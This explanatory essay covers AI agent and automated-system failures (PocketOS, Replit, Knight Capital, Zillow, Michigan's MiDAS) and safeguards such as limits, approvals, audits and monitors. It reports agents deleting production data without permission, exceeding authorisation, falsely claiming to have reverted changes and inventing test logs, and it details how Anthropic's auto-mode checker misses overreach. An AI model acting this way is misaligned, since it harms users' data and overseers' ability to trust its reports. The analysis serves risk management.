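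The backups seemed to have been deleted too. Crane believed that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, and quotes its documentation as saying that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab says that the command also deleted the backup entries, which made the backups look unavailable, but that Railway kept separate disaster copies at another site. PocketOS could not see those copies and restored the newest backup it could find, which was three months old.

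The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell PocketOS whether it could recover the data. Railway then recovered it, and according to Abdelwahab, PocketOS has all its data back. The damage was therefore a few days of disruption and manual work, not the loss of three months of records that Crane's post describes.

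The two accounts also differ about the token. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict what a token could do. Abdelwahab lists tokens with narrower permissions that already existed, but concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. A token meant for web domains could delete a database. People who deleted something through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but Railway only later added a delay for deletion commands sent by programs.

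When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the process that led to the command. The evidence for the token and the command is stronger, since Railway confirms both.

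The error was obvious and quickly detected. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the command had already taken effect, so fast detection could not prevent the damage. The repair also created a less obvious problem, because customers who had joined in the past three months were missing from the restored database while the payment service Stripe continued to bill them. Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to fix.

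In a similar case in July 2025, Replit's agent, which builds software from a user's instructions, deleted data from the production database of one user, the investor Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version would not work. He tried anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive announced an automatic separation between development and production databases, among other changes. In both cases the data was recoverable although it first seemed not to be, and a user who believed the agent might not have tried to recover it.

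### 547 reports from programmers

Single cases cannot show which failures are common. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examines a larger set, drawn from 16,586 problem reports about 13 AI models and programming tools on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Three language models voted on each report and selected 789 that appeared to describe a safety failure during ordinary work. The first author and two trained annotators read those and confirmed 547.

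| What the agent did | Incidents | Share of the 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an instruction or constraint | 221 | 40.4% |
| Permanently deleted data, code or files without permission | 134 | 24.5% |
| Got round a limit on what it was authorised to do | 100 | 18.3% |
| Claimed to have done something without evidence that it had | 86 | 15.7% |
| Produced false evidence, such as an invented test log | 53 | 9.7% |
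| Presented flawed or unverified work as sound | 50 | 9.1% |

An incident can appear in several rows, so the last three rows together cover between 16 and 35 percent of the incidents. Al Hasan and Biswas call the fourth row "deception", but they use the word for the observable pattern and make no claim about intent.

In one incident, a developer told an agent to add code to a live system without modifying anything already there. The agent changed a configuration file, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent replied that it had reversed the change and that a comparison of the files showed no differences, but the change was still there. An agent's statement that it has finished is often the first signal of the outcome that a person receives. The developer could check this claim by running the comparison independently.

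Another incident shows how losses from an unnoticed error build up. A developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a 35-megabyte dataset, small enough for almost any database. The agent chose a $375-a-month database meant for large companies and duplicated other services. Everything worked, and no warning appeared. Six months later the developer received a $2,400 bill for services that should have cost about $30. If someone had checked the cost after one month, the loss would have been around $400.

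The percentages are shares of reported failures, not of all the work agents do. Although 40.4 percent of the incidents involved a broken instruction, this does not mean that agents break instructions in 40.4 percent of jobs. The 19.2 percent in the earlier experiment on overstepping is a rate per run, because the researchers knew how many runs there were. Similarly, over 65 percent of the incidents arose while agents were fixing bugs or configuring systems, which may mean that such work is risky or only that people often use agents for it.

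Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the incidents, nearly 60 percent, as high or critical in severity. A high share is to be expected, because people seldom report trivial mistakes. The top severity category is also broad enough to include the $2,400 cloud bill.

The reports often lack the detail needed to tell whether the model or the software around it was at fault. In a sample of 15 incidents, too few to give reliable proportions, the researchers attributed nine to the model and six to the surrounding software. A better model might have prevented the nine, but preventing the other six would probably have required changes to permissions or tools.

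Forty-eight of the 547 incidents involved a financial loss. The reports concern programming tools, so they are unlikely to cover wrong refunds, supplier payments or trades, and the absence of such errors from the reports is not evidence that they are rare. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data-security software, so it has an interest in reporting a high number.

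### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs traded shares that no customer had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier:

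1. Knight's router, the program that sent orders to the market, split each customer order into smaller ones. An old feature of the router, called Power Peg, stopped sending them once it had counted enough completed trades to fill the customer's order.
2. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to another part of the router, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.
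3. In July 2012 Knight began replacing Power Peg with new code on eight servers. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed the eighth server, and nobody checked the work.
4. On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the setting switched on Power Peg, which sent order after order because nothing told it to stop.

The router produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight unintentionally ended up owning about $3.5 billion of some shares and owing $3.15 billion of others.

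Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC reasonably treats them as a missed opportunity, but its order doesn't give the number of similar emails that staff received on an ordinary morning. If they received hundreds, they might not have noticed 97 more.

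When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large and growing position in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Another part of Knight's system promptly and correctly registered that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router, the program placing the orders.

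Staff also could not identify the fault from the signal. The account combined positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where each position came from. They tried removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, but the old code was still there, and those servers began making the same mistake.

The loss averaged about $10 million for each minute of trading. It did not build up evenly, since it depended on the prices at which Knight later sold the shares, but an automatic stop in the first minute would have prevented most of it. A new SEC rule already required brokers to apply limits before orders reached the market. According to the SEC (2013), Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under that rule, without admitting or denying the findings.

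Knight had received a warning the year before. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote live prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. The firm corrected that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

The SEC's order does not include enough data to calculate an overall error rate. Power Peg mishandled the 212 orders it received, but the SEC does not report how many orders the router handled correctly that day.

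### Zillow's houses

A company that buys houses may wait months to learn whether it paid too much, while a trading firm can see its position within seconds. Zillow, a US property website, used its own valuation models to help it buy houses, then repaired and resold them. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the house-buying business. Its third-quarter results that year included a write-down of about $304 million because it had bought houses for more than it now expected to sell them for.

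With a delay this long, an overpricing error repeats on every purchase until the first results arrive. Suppose a company buys 100 houses a week, pays $10,000 too much for each, and resells them after five months. It will have bought about 2,200 houses and overpaid by $22 million before its first resale. It can shorten the delay by comparing its purchases with recent sales nearby, though those comparisons may contain the same mistakes as the model's prices.

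A faster signal might even be misleading. Owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high, so a model that overpays will have more of its offers accepted. An agent that adjusted its prices to buy more houses would make the error worse.

Even a resale at a loss does not prove that the models overvalued the house, because the market may have fallen after a reasonable purchase. The write-down is a total for many houses, so it does not show what share of them the models overvalued.

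### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, a computer system called MiDAS decided whether people in Michigan had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. In many cases, no employee was involved in the finding or the penalty. Plaintiffs in a later lawsuit said their pay, tax refunds and other assets were seized.

One documented cause of errors was averaging a quarter's wages over all its weeks. Suppose a woman earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and claims benefits for the remaining seven weeks. Her employer reports only the quarterly total. Averaged over 13 weeks, that is $600 a week, including the weeks in which she had no work. She therefore appears to have hidden wages, although both she and her employer reported the truth.

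The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72 percent of one set of reversals to wage averaging, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Employees had played some part in these cases, but an employee who started from the same averaged wages could easily reach the same wrong conclusion as the computer.

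The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency eventually reviewed every fraud finding from the period that had not gone to appeal, and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency made the finding | Cases | Reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
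| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported earlier that a higher share of the fraud findings, 93 percent, were wrong, but that figure came from a review of only some of the cases.

The lower reversal rate in the second row suggests that investigators prevented some errors, but the cases the system referred to them may have differed from the rest. Even if investigators did help, they still missed about 9,900 wrong findings.

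According to the agency, most of the reversed fraud findings involved people who had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS was used to judge intent from payment data, which can show that someone received too much but contains little evidence of why.

The 85 percent is the share of accusations that were wrong. The false alarm rate, as used earlier, is the share of right results that a checker flags, so calculating it would require the number of honest claims that MiDAS examined. If MiDAS had examined a million honest claims, 44,100 wrong accusations would be a false alarm rate of about 4 percent, which might have looked acceptable in a test. Most of the accusations would still have been wrong, because fraudulent claims were much rarer than honest ones. The review also covered only people whom the agency had accused, so it could not count fraud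 that the system missed.

### Why the errors lasted almost two years

MiDAS had no outside check comparable to a bank statement or a resale price. Almost the only people who could tell that a finding was wrong were the people accused, and few of them appealed. Appeals settled 4,955 fraud cases from the period, or about 7 percent of the total. The agency later reversed 70 percent of the findings that nobody had appealed, so the low appeal rate was poor evidence that the findings were sound.

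Some people may not have known of the accusation in time. The Michigan AFL-CIO's *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI "Robofraud" & Veterans Home*, a union federation's hostile summary of a February 2016 state audit, describes messages sent to obscure online mailboxes, often after delays of six months or more. FOX 17 (2016) reported that a later audit found the agency needed to explain more clearly why it was accusing people.

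Appeals still gave some warning. The February audit included a graph of appeals waiting for a judge, and according to FOX 17 (2016) the number peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, four months before the agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone. But the backlog had begun to grow in June 2013, before MiDAS started, and it included other disputes, so a manager could have blamed it on a shortage of judges.

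The delay was 22 months if the agency is taken to have acted in August 2015. Compensation took far longer. In 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, and a class action that began in 2015 ended in a separate $20 million settlement, which a court approved in January 2024. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the number of plaintiffs at about 3,000, so the settlement averages roughly $6,700 per plaintiff.

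These sums understate the harm. In 2019, Michigan's Supreme Court limited the class to people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022), which left out many whom MiDAS had accused earlier. The refunds also do not reflect the hardship of families who went without the money for several years.

| System | Known error rate | Time until the operator stopped it | Established cost |
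|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital's router | 212 orders mishandled, out of an unknown total | About 45 minutes | Over $460 million, plus a $12 million penalty |
| Zillow's home buying | Unknown | Months | About $304 million written down in one quarter |
| Michigan's fraud system | 85% of unappealed computer-only findings reversed | 22 months | Over $20.8 million in refunds and a $20 million settlement |

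Knight had the shortest delay and the largest loss because its program, unlike Michigan's, could make thousands of trades in a second or two. As in the earlier calculation of the cost of delay, the number of transactions committed before the stop matters more than the elapsed time, and the size of each transaction also matters.

### From incidents to error rates

Incident reports seldom give the total number of jobs, which is needed to judge how often agents fail. Ten destroyed databases would be alarming among 1,000 jobs but much less so among 10 million. A few tools, such as Claude Code, account for a large share of the incidents that Al Hasan and Biswas collected, which the researchers attribute to the tools' popularity and the activity on their issue trackers. Without the number of jobs each tool performed, their data cannot show which tools fail most often.

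Reports also over-represent errors that are sudden and easy to see. Suppose agents at various companies cause 10 database deletions and 1,000 silent wrong payments. If half of the deletions become public but only one in 500 of the wrong payments does, the public record will contain five deletions and two wrong payments. Deletions would make up about 70 percent of known incidents but only about 1 percent of all incidents. A company that planned its checks around the public record would then protect its databases well but have too few checks on its payments.

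Investigators work backwards from a known disaster, which makes the decisive mistake look more obvious than it was. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented Knight's loss, which is very plausible. But the SEC did not examine firms that skipped this check and had no accident, or firms that did the check and still missed a server, so its order cannot show how much a second check reduces risk in general.

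The older systems also fail differently from agents. Knight's router and MiDAS applied fixed rules, so their errors were systematic. A language model can make errors of that kind, as with the credit notes, but it may also handle one invoice correctly and misread an identical one an hour later. The inquiries provide little guidance on such random errors. They are more useful on failures in the arrangements around a program, such as a limit that is not enforced or an accusation that never reaches the accused, because these would happen in the same way if a language model made the decisions.

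Researchers can measure the error rates missing from incident reports by turning incidents into tests, as in the earlier experiment on overstepping. The invoice company could do this on a smaller scale. After finding one payment mistakenly sent to a supplier with a similar name, it could collect every pair of similar supplier names in its records, create test invoices for each pair, and count how often the agent chooses the wrong supplier.

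## Limits, approvals, reconciliation and undo

A company that pays the wrong supplier may not find out for weeks. Until then, it depends on safeguards it has added itself: limits and approvals before a transaction, reconciliation and audits afterward, and arrangements that make mistakes easy to reverse.

### Limits outside the agent's reach

A value limit caps the size of one transaction, and a volume limit caps the number or total value of transactions in a given period. The invoice company pays about 500 invoices, worth $1 million in total, each working day. If a fault makes its agent pay the same $2,000 invoice once a second from the start of the day, a daily limit of $1.5 million stops it after 750 payments, or twelve and a half minutes. A limit of $10,000 per supplier per day stops it after five payments. The tighter limit also holds up more genuine payments, such as a large quarterly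 bill, and neither limit stops a single $2,000 payment to the wrong supplier.

The US rule for automated trading is a useful model because the trader does not control the limits. In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers that send orders directly to an exchange for themselves or for customers. Brokers must have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or appear to be erroneous. According to JD Supra, a site that publishes legal articles, these controls must be automated and act before the trade. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), published in the Federal Register, also requires that the broker have direct and exclusive control of them, with limited exceptions, and that surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades.

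For the invoice company, the equivalent is a limit in the payment software or at the bank, protected by a password the agent doesn't have. AllPath, the trading agent described earlier, worked under limits like this. An instruction never to pay more than $10,000 is much weaker because it works only when the agent follows it. In the earlier experiment, agents exceeded their instructions in 19.2 percent of runs. Knight Capital also had a limit, but it wasn't connected to the program that sent the orders.

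Firms can have the required limits and still set them badly. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, which supervises US brokers, lists several such faults: thresholds that are unreasonable for the firm's business, temporary increases with no procedure for reversing them, and separate controls that nobody considers together. For example, if the invoice company ran four agents with a daily limit of $1 million each, its combined limit would be $4 million a day.

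Regulators have begun to address AI agents directly. FINRA's *GenAI* lists agents that act without human approval, or beyond the user's intended authority, as risks. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investments at speed and scale. Firms must work out which of these activities require authorisation.

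### Dry runs and payment keys

A dry run lists the effects of a change without committing it. Suppose a supplier called Norton moves to a new bank, and the agent writes a command that updates the account number on every record containing that name. The dry run lists 14 records, although the agent meant to change one. A program can compare the two numbers and block the update. In the PocketOS case, a list naming the production database would have shown that the deletion reached beyond the test environment.

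Dry runs are good at catching changes that affect too much, but they don't help when the effect looks ordinary. A dry run of a payment to the wrong supplier, for example, would list one payment of $2,000. Records can also change between the dry run and the commit, so the software should repeat the comparison just before committing.

A different problem arises when the agent sends a payment and the connection fails before the bank replies. The agent can't tell whether the money moved. If it tries again, it may pay twice. If it doesn't, the supplier may get nothing. Programmers deal with this by using an idempotency key, a label that makes a repeated request harmless:

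1. The company's software gives each incoming invoice its own key.
2. It sends the key with the payment order.
3. The payment service stores the key and the result.
4. If another order arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result and moves no money.

Suppose ten of the month's 10,000 replies go missing, but the payments behind eight of them went through. Without idempotency keys, automatic retries would pay those eight invoices twice, costing $16,000.

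The company has to choose the key carefully. If the agent makes up a new key for every attempt, the service treats each retry as a new payment. If the key consists of only the supplier and the amount, the service will block the second of two identical monthly bills. Including the agent's choice of supplier is also risky, because a retry that picks a different supplier would get a different key, and the company would pay both. Even a well-chosen key can't reveal that the first payment went to the wrong supplier, or that a supplier sent the same bill twice under different numbers.

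### When a human approval pays for itself

Suppose 0.5 percent of payments are wrong, a reviewer catches 80 percent of the wrong ones, and each wrong payment that gets through costs $2,000. Of 10,000 payments, 50 are wrong and the reviewer catches 40, which saves $80,000, or $8 per review. In general, a review is worth its cost if

error rate × catch rate × loss > cost of a review.

If the loss is $200 instead of $2,000, the review is worth only 80 cents. A five-minute review costs $3.33 at a wage of $40 an hour, so it is worthwhile for the larger loss but not the smaller one. The break-even loss is about $833.

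The loss from a wrong payment is the amount the company fails to recover plus the cost of trying to recover it, so it can be much smaller than the payment. If the company usually gets back 60 percent of a wrong $2,000 payment, the loss is $800 and the review is worth $3.20, slightly less than it costs. Approval in advance is therefore less worthwhile when payments are easy to recover.

The company can do better by reviewing the payments most likely to be wrong. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a call for firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. A trigger might be a new supplier, a changed bank account or a name that closely resembles another. Suppose such payments make up 5 percent of the total but contain half the errors. Their error rate is then 5 percent,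 and reviewing one is worth $80. Reviewing one of the others is worth $4.21, not much more than the $3.33 it costs.

The formula leaves out the cost of false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly stops 2 percent of correct payments, and each false alarm costs $20 in delay and phone calls, the average review costs about 40 cents more. The formula also undervalues a review that uncovers a systematic error, because the company can then prevent the same error in later payments. It treats one ruinous loss like many small ones with the same total, but a company that could not survive a $5 million mistake needs a hard limit regardless of the average loss.

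### Approval fatigue

People who approve one small action after another may catch far fewer than 80 percent of errors. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of its programming agent accepted 93 percent of permission requests. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent.

Whether people reject unsafe commands is a better test of their care than how often they approve requests, since most commands are safe and deserve approval. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early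 in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic's auto mode replaces human review with a model that checks risky actions before they run. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The human testers rejected only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to just 89.6 percent.

The table uses these catch rates in the review formula, with a 0.5 percent error rate and a $2,000 loss. Applying catch rates for commands to payments is optimistic, because a clearly dangerous command is easier to recognise than a supplier with the wrong name.

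| Reviewer | Catch rate | Value of one review |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, as assumed above | 80% | $8.00 |
| Testers, early in a session | 17% | $1.70 |
| Testers, whole study | 13.6% | $1.36 |
| Testers, after 50 or more requests | 5% | $0.50 |
| Auto mode | 89% | $8.90 |

At $40 an hour, even a one-minute review costs 67 cents, so the tired reviewer costs more than the errors they prevent. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than an accountant approving real payments. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the comparison.

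Auto mode did less well on real misbehaviour. It missed 17 percent of 52 cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 30 percent. It wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. The quick first check alone missed only 6.6 percent of the 52 cases but wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions, so Anthropic added a slower second check of whatever the first one flags. The second check clears most of the false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions.

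In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change to a program hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Similarly, a manager who tells the invoice agent to settle what the company owes Norton hasn't agreed to a change in Norton's bank details.

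One of Anthropic's examples is much like the wrong-supplier error. A user asked an agent to cancel a job, and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode should block this because the user never specified that job. Auto mode's checker receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might be persuasive, and its tool results, which might contain an attacker's instructions. A payment checker built this way wouldn't receive the invoice, so it could flag a supplier that the user hadn't named but couldn't check whether the supplier was correct.

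The catch rate also depends heavily on the test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81 percent of risky actions in a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous cases. Many of the missed actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without a check. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

People may pay closer attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Anthropic found that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests, although this may be because plans contain more to disagree with. Still, the invoice company would probably benefit more from having an employee examine 30 new suppliers a week than from having one click through 500 payments a day.

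Some financial regulators doubt that human approval is much of a safeguard. Executives at the Bank of England and the international Financial Stability Board suggest that keeping overall accountability matters more, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026).

### Reconciliation and random audits

To reconcile the ledger with the bank statement, a program matches ledger entries to bank entries by reference, amount and date, then lists the unmatched entries from both. The program has to compare individual entries because a $300 overpayment and a $300 underpayment leave the totals equal.

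If an agent pays the wrong supplier, the ledger and the bank statement will still agree, since both follow the agent's instruction. A statement of account from the right supplier would reveal the error by listing as unpaid an invoice that the ledger shows as paid. The company could request these statements every month instead of waiting for reminders, though they would still miss an overpayment that the supplier chose not to mention. The agent that makes the payments should not be able to edit the ledger or the supplier's statement during the comparison, because it could remove a difference without explaining it.

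Random audits can find errors even when all the records agree, if the auditor checks outside evidence, such as the purchasing department's own account of what it ordered. Their main weakness is that they are slow. In the earlier example, 50 of the month's 10,000 documents are credit notes that the agent reads as invoices. An auditor who checks ten random payments a day and recognises 80 percent of the errors needs 250 checks on average to find the first one, which takes 25 working days. By then the company has wrongly paid out about $125,000.

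Doubling the audit to 20 payments a day halves the average delay and saves about $62,500 if none of the money is recovered. The extra checks cost $3.33 each, or about $670 a month, so they pay for themselves if a systematic error of this size appears more than once every eight years or so. If the company could recover most of the money, the error would have to appear more often to justify them.

Auditors can also weight the sample by value. In monetary-unit sampling, they select dollars at random and examine the payment that contains each one. If an auditor selects 100 evenly spaced dollars from the month's $20 million, a $2,000 payment has a 1 percent chance of inspection, a $20,000 payment has a 10 percent chance, and any payment of $200,000 or more is certain to be inspected. This method finds large overpayments efficiently but is poor at finding underpayments, and it misses invoices that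 the agent never paid because they have no dollars to select.

### Automatic stops

An automatic stop pauses the agent when a measurement crosses a threshold. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, stops and asks a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

A lower threshold stops a faulty agent sooner but causes more false stops. Suppose the bank normally rejects 1 percent of the company's payments, or five a day. If the agent stops at the twelfth rejection in a day, and rejections are independent, chance alone will stop it about once every nine months. If a fault raises the rejection rate to 5 percent, the agent will reach the threshold after about 240 payments, or roughly half a day's work. A threshold on rejections can't catch wrong payments that the bank accepts.

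A stop can also leave work half finished, with some payments sent and others only recorded in the ledger. DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a research paper from Dubai's financial regulator that is expressly not guidance, discusses completing unfinished work and reconciling outcomes as part of recovery. Payment keys help here too, because the agent can resend orders that may not have gone through without paying anyone twice.

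### Making a result wait for objections

A reversal period gives people a fixed time to object before a change becomes permanent. Railway, for example, allows 48 hours to undo deletions made through its website. Payments are harder to undo. A company that has sent a bank transfer may need the recipient's cooperation to get it back, so it is safer to hold the payment before the money leaves.

UMA, a system for settling facts on a blockchain, uses objections as its main check. A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers. Programs called smart contracts can run on it and pay out money automatically, but they can't look up outside facts, such as the result of a match. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that they depend on an oracle, a system that supplies the data. Many oracles have several servers fetch the data independently and combine the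 answers. This protects against a dishonest server, but the answer will still be wrong if the original source is wrong.

UMA's "optimistic" oracle accepts an answer unless someone disputes it:

1. A person or program proposes an answer and puts down a deposit.
2. A challenge period begins. Its length depends on the contract; here, take it to be 48 hours.
3. If nobody objects in that time, the answer becomes final and the contract acts on it.
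4. A challenger who objects must also put down a deposit. Holders of UMA's own currency then vote on the answer, and the losing side forfeits its deposit, part of which goes to the winner.

The customer-service agent Fin also treats silence as success, but nobody earns money by objecting to its answers. UMA pays people to look for errors, but the payment has to be large enough. Suppose a successful challenger gains $250 and an unsuccessful one loses $500. A challenge is then worthwhile only for someone who is more than two-thirds sure of being right. Someone who checks every answer perfectly earns an average of $1.25 per check if 0.5 percent of answers are wrong, but only 25 cents if 0.1 percent are wrong. People may therefore stop checking as the answers become more accurate.

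The invoice company could hold each payment for 48 hours and tell the supplier where the money is going. The notice must go to the address on the invoice, not to the supplier the agent picked. The hold would not protect against forged invoices, because the notice would go to the forger's address.

### Loosening the checks in stages

Utah is testing an arrangement in which human review decreases as an AI system builds up a record. Since October 2026, the state has allowed Nolla Health to offer an AI system that prescribes acne treatments. Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) reports that a doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the second stage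 as covering 500 patients, which would bring the total for the first two stages to 600.

The pilot also limits the system to preapproved topical treatments and excludes severe acne. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) prevents Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's output, which gives the company a reason to find errors itself.

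An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. By the 3/*n* rule, a record without a single error would still allow these error rates, at 95 percent confidence:

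| Pilot | Patients reviewed | Highest error rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla, after the first stage | 100 | 3% |
| Nolla, at the 500th patient | 500 | 0.6% |
| Doctronic, after the first stage | 250 | 1.2% |
| Doctronic, after the second stage | 1,250 | 0.24% |

These limits assume that the doctors notice every error, and they apply only to the average patient. If Doctronic's 1,250 patients were spread evenly over 192 drugs, there would be fewer than seven patients per drug. Even seven correct renewals of one drug are compatible with an error rate of over a third for that drug.

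A record with no disagreements is unlikely in any case. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its system's recommendations. If they disagree with 4 percent, the chance of 100 agreements in a row is less than 2 percent. Four disagreements in the first 100 patients would be compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 9 percent, and 20 in the first 500 with a rate of up to about 6 percent.

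Those disagreements need not be errors by the AI. In Doctronic's first five months, reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of the renewals its system recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A second doctor then reviewed the rest, which raised the share approved by at least one doctor to 97 percent. The second doctors therefore approved about two-thirds of the renewals that the first doctors had objected to. A pilot needs a rule for deciding which doctor is right before it counts errors.

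In Nolla's second stage, a doctor reviews the prescriptions daily after the system has issued them, so an error may go unnoticed for about a day. That is probably tolerable for a cream that a patient can stop using. The delay may be much longer in the third stage. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, doctors check 20 of them, and an update introduces a fault that affects 1 percent of all prescriptions. The doctors will take five weeks on average to come across the first faulty prescription in their sample, and by then about 50 patients will have received one.
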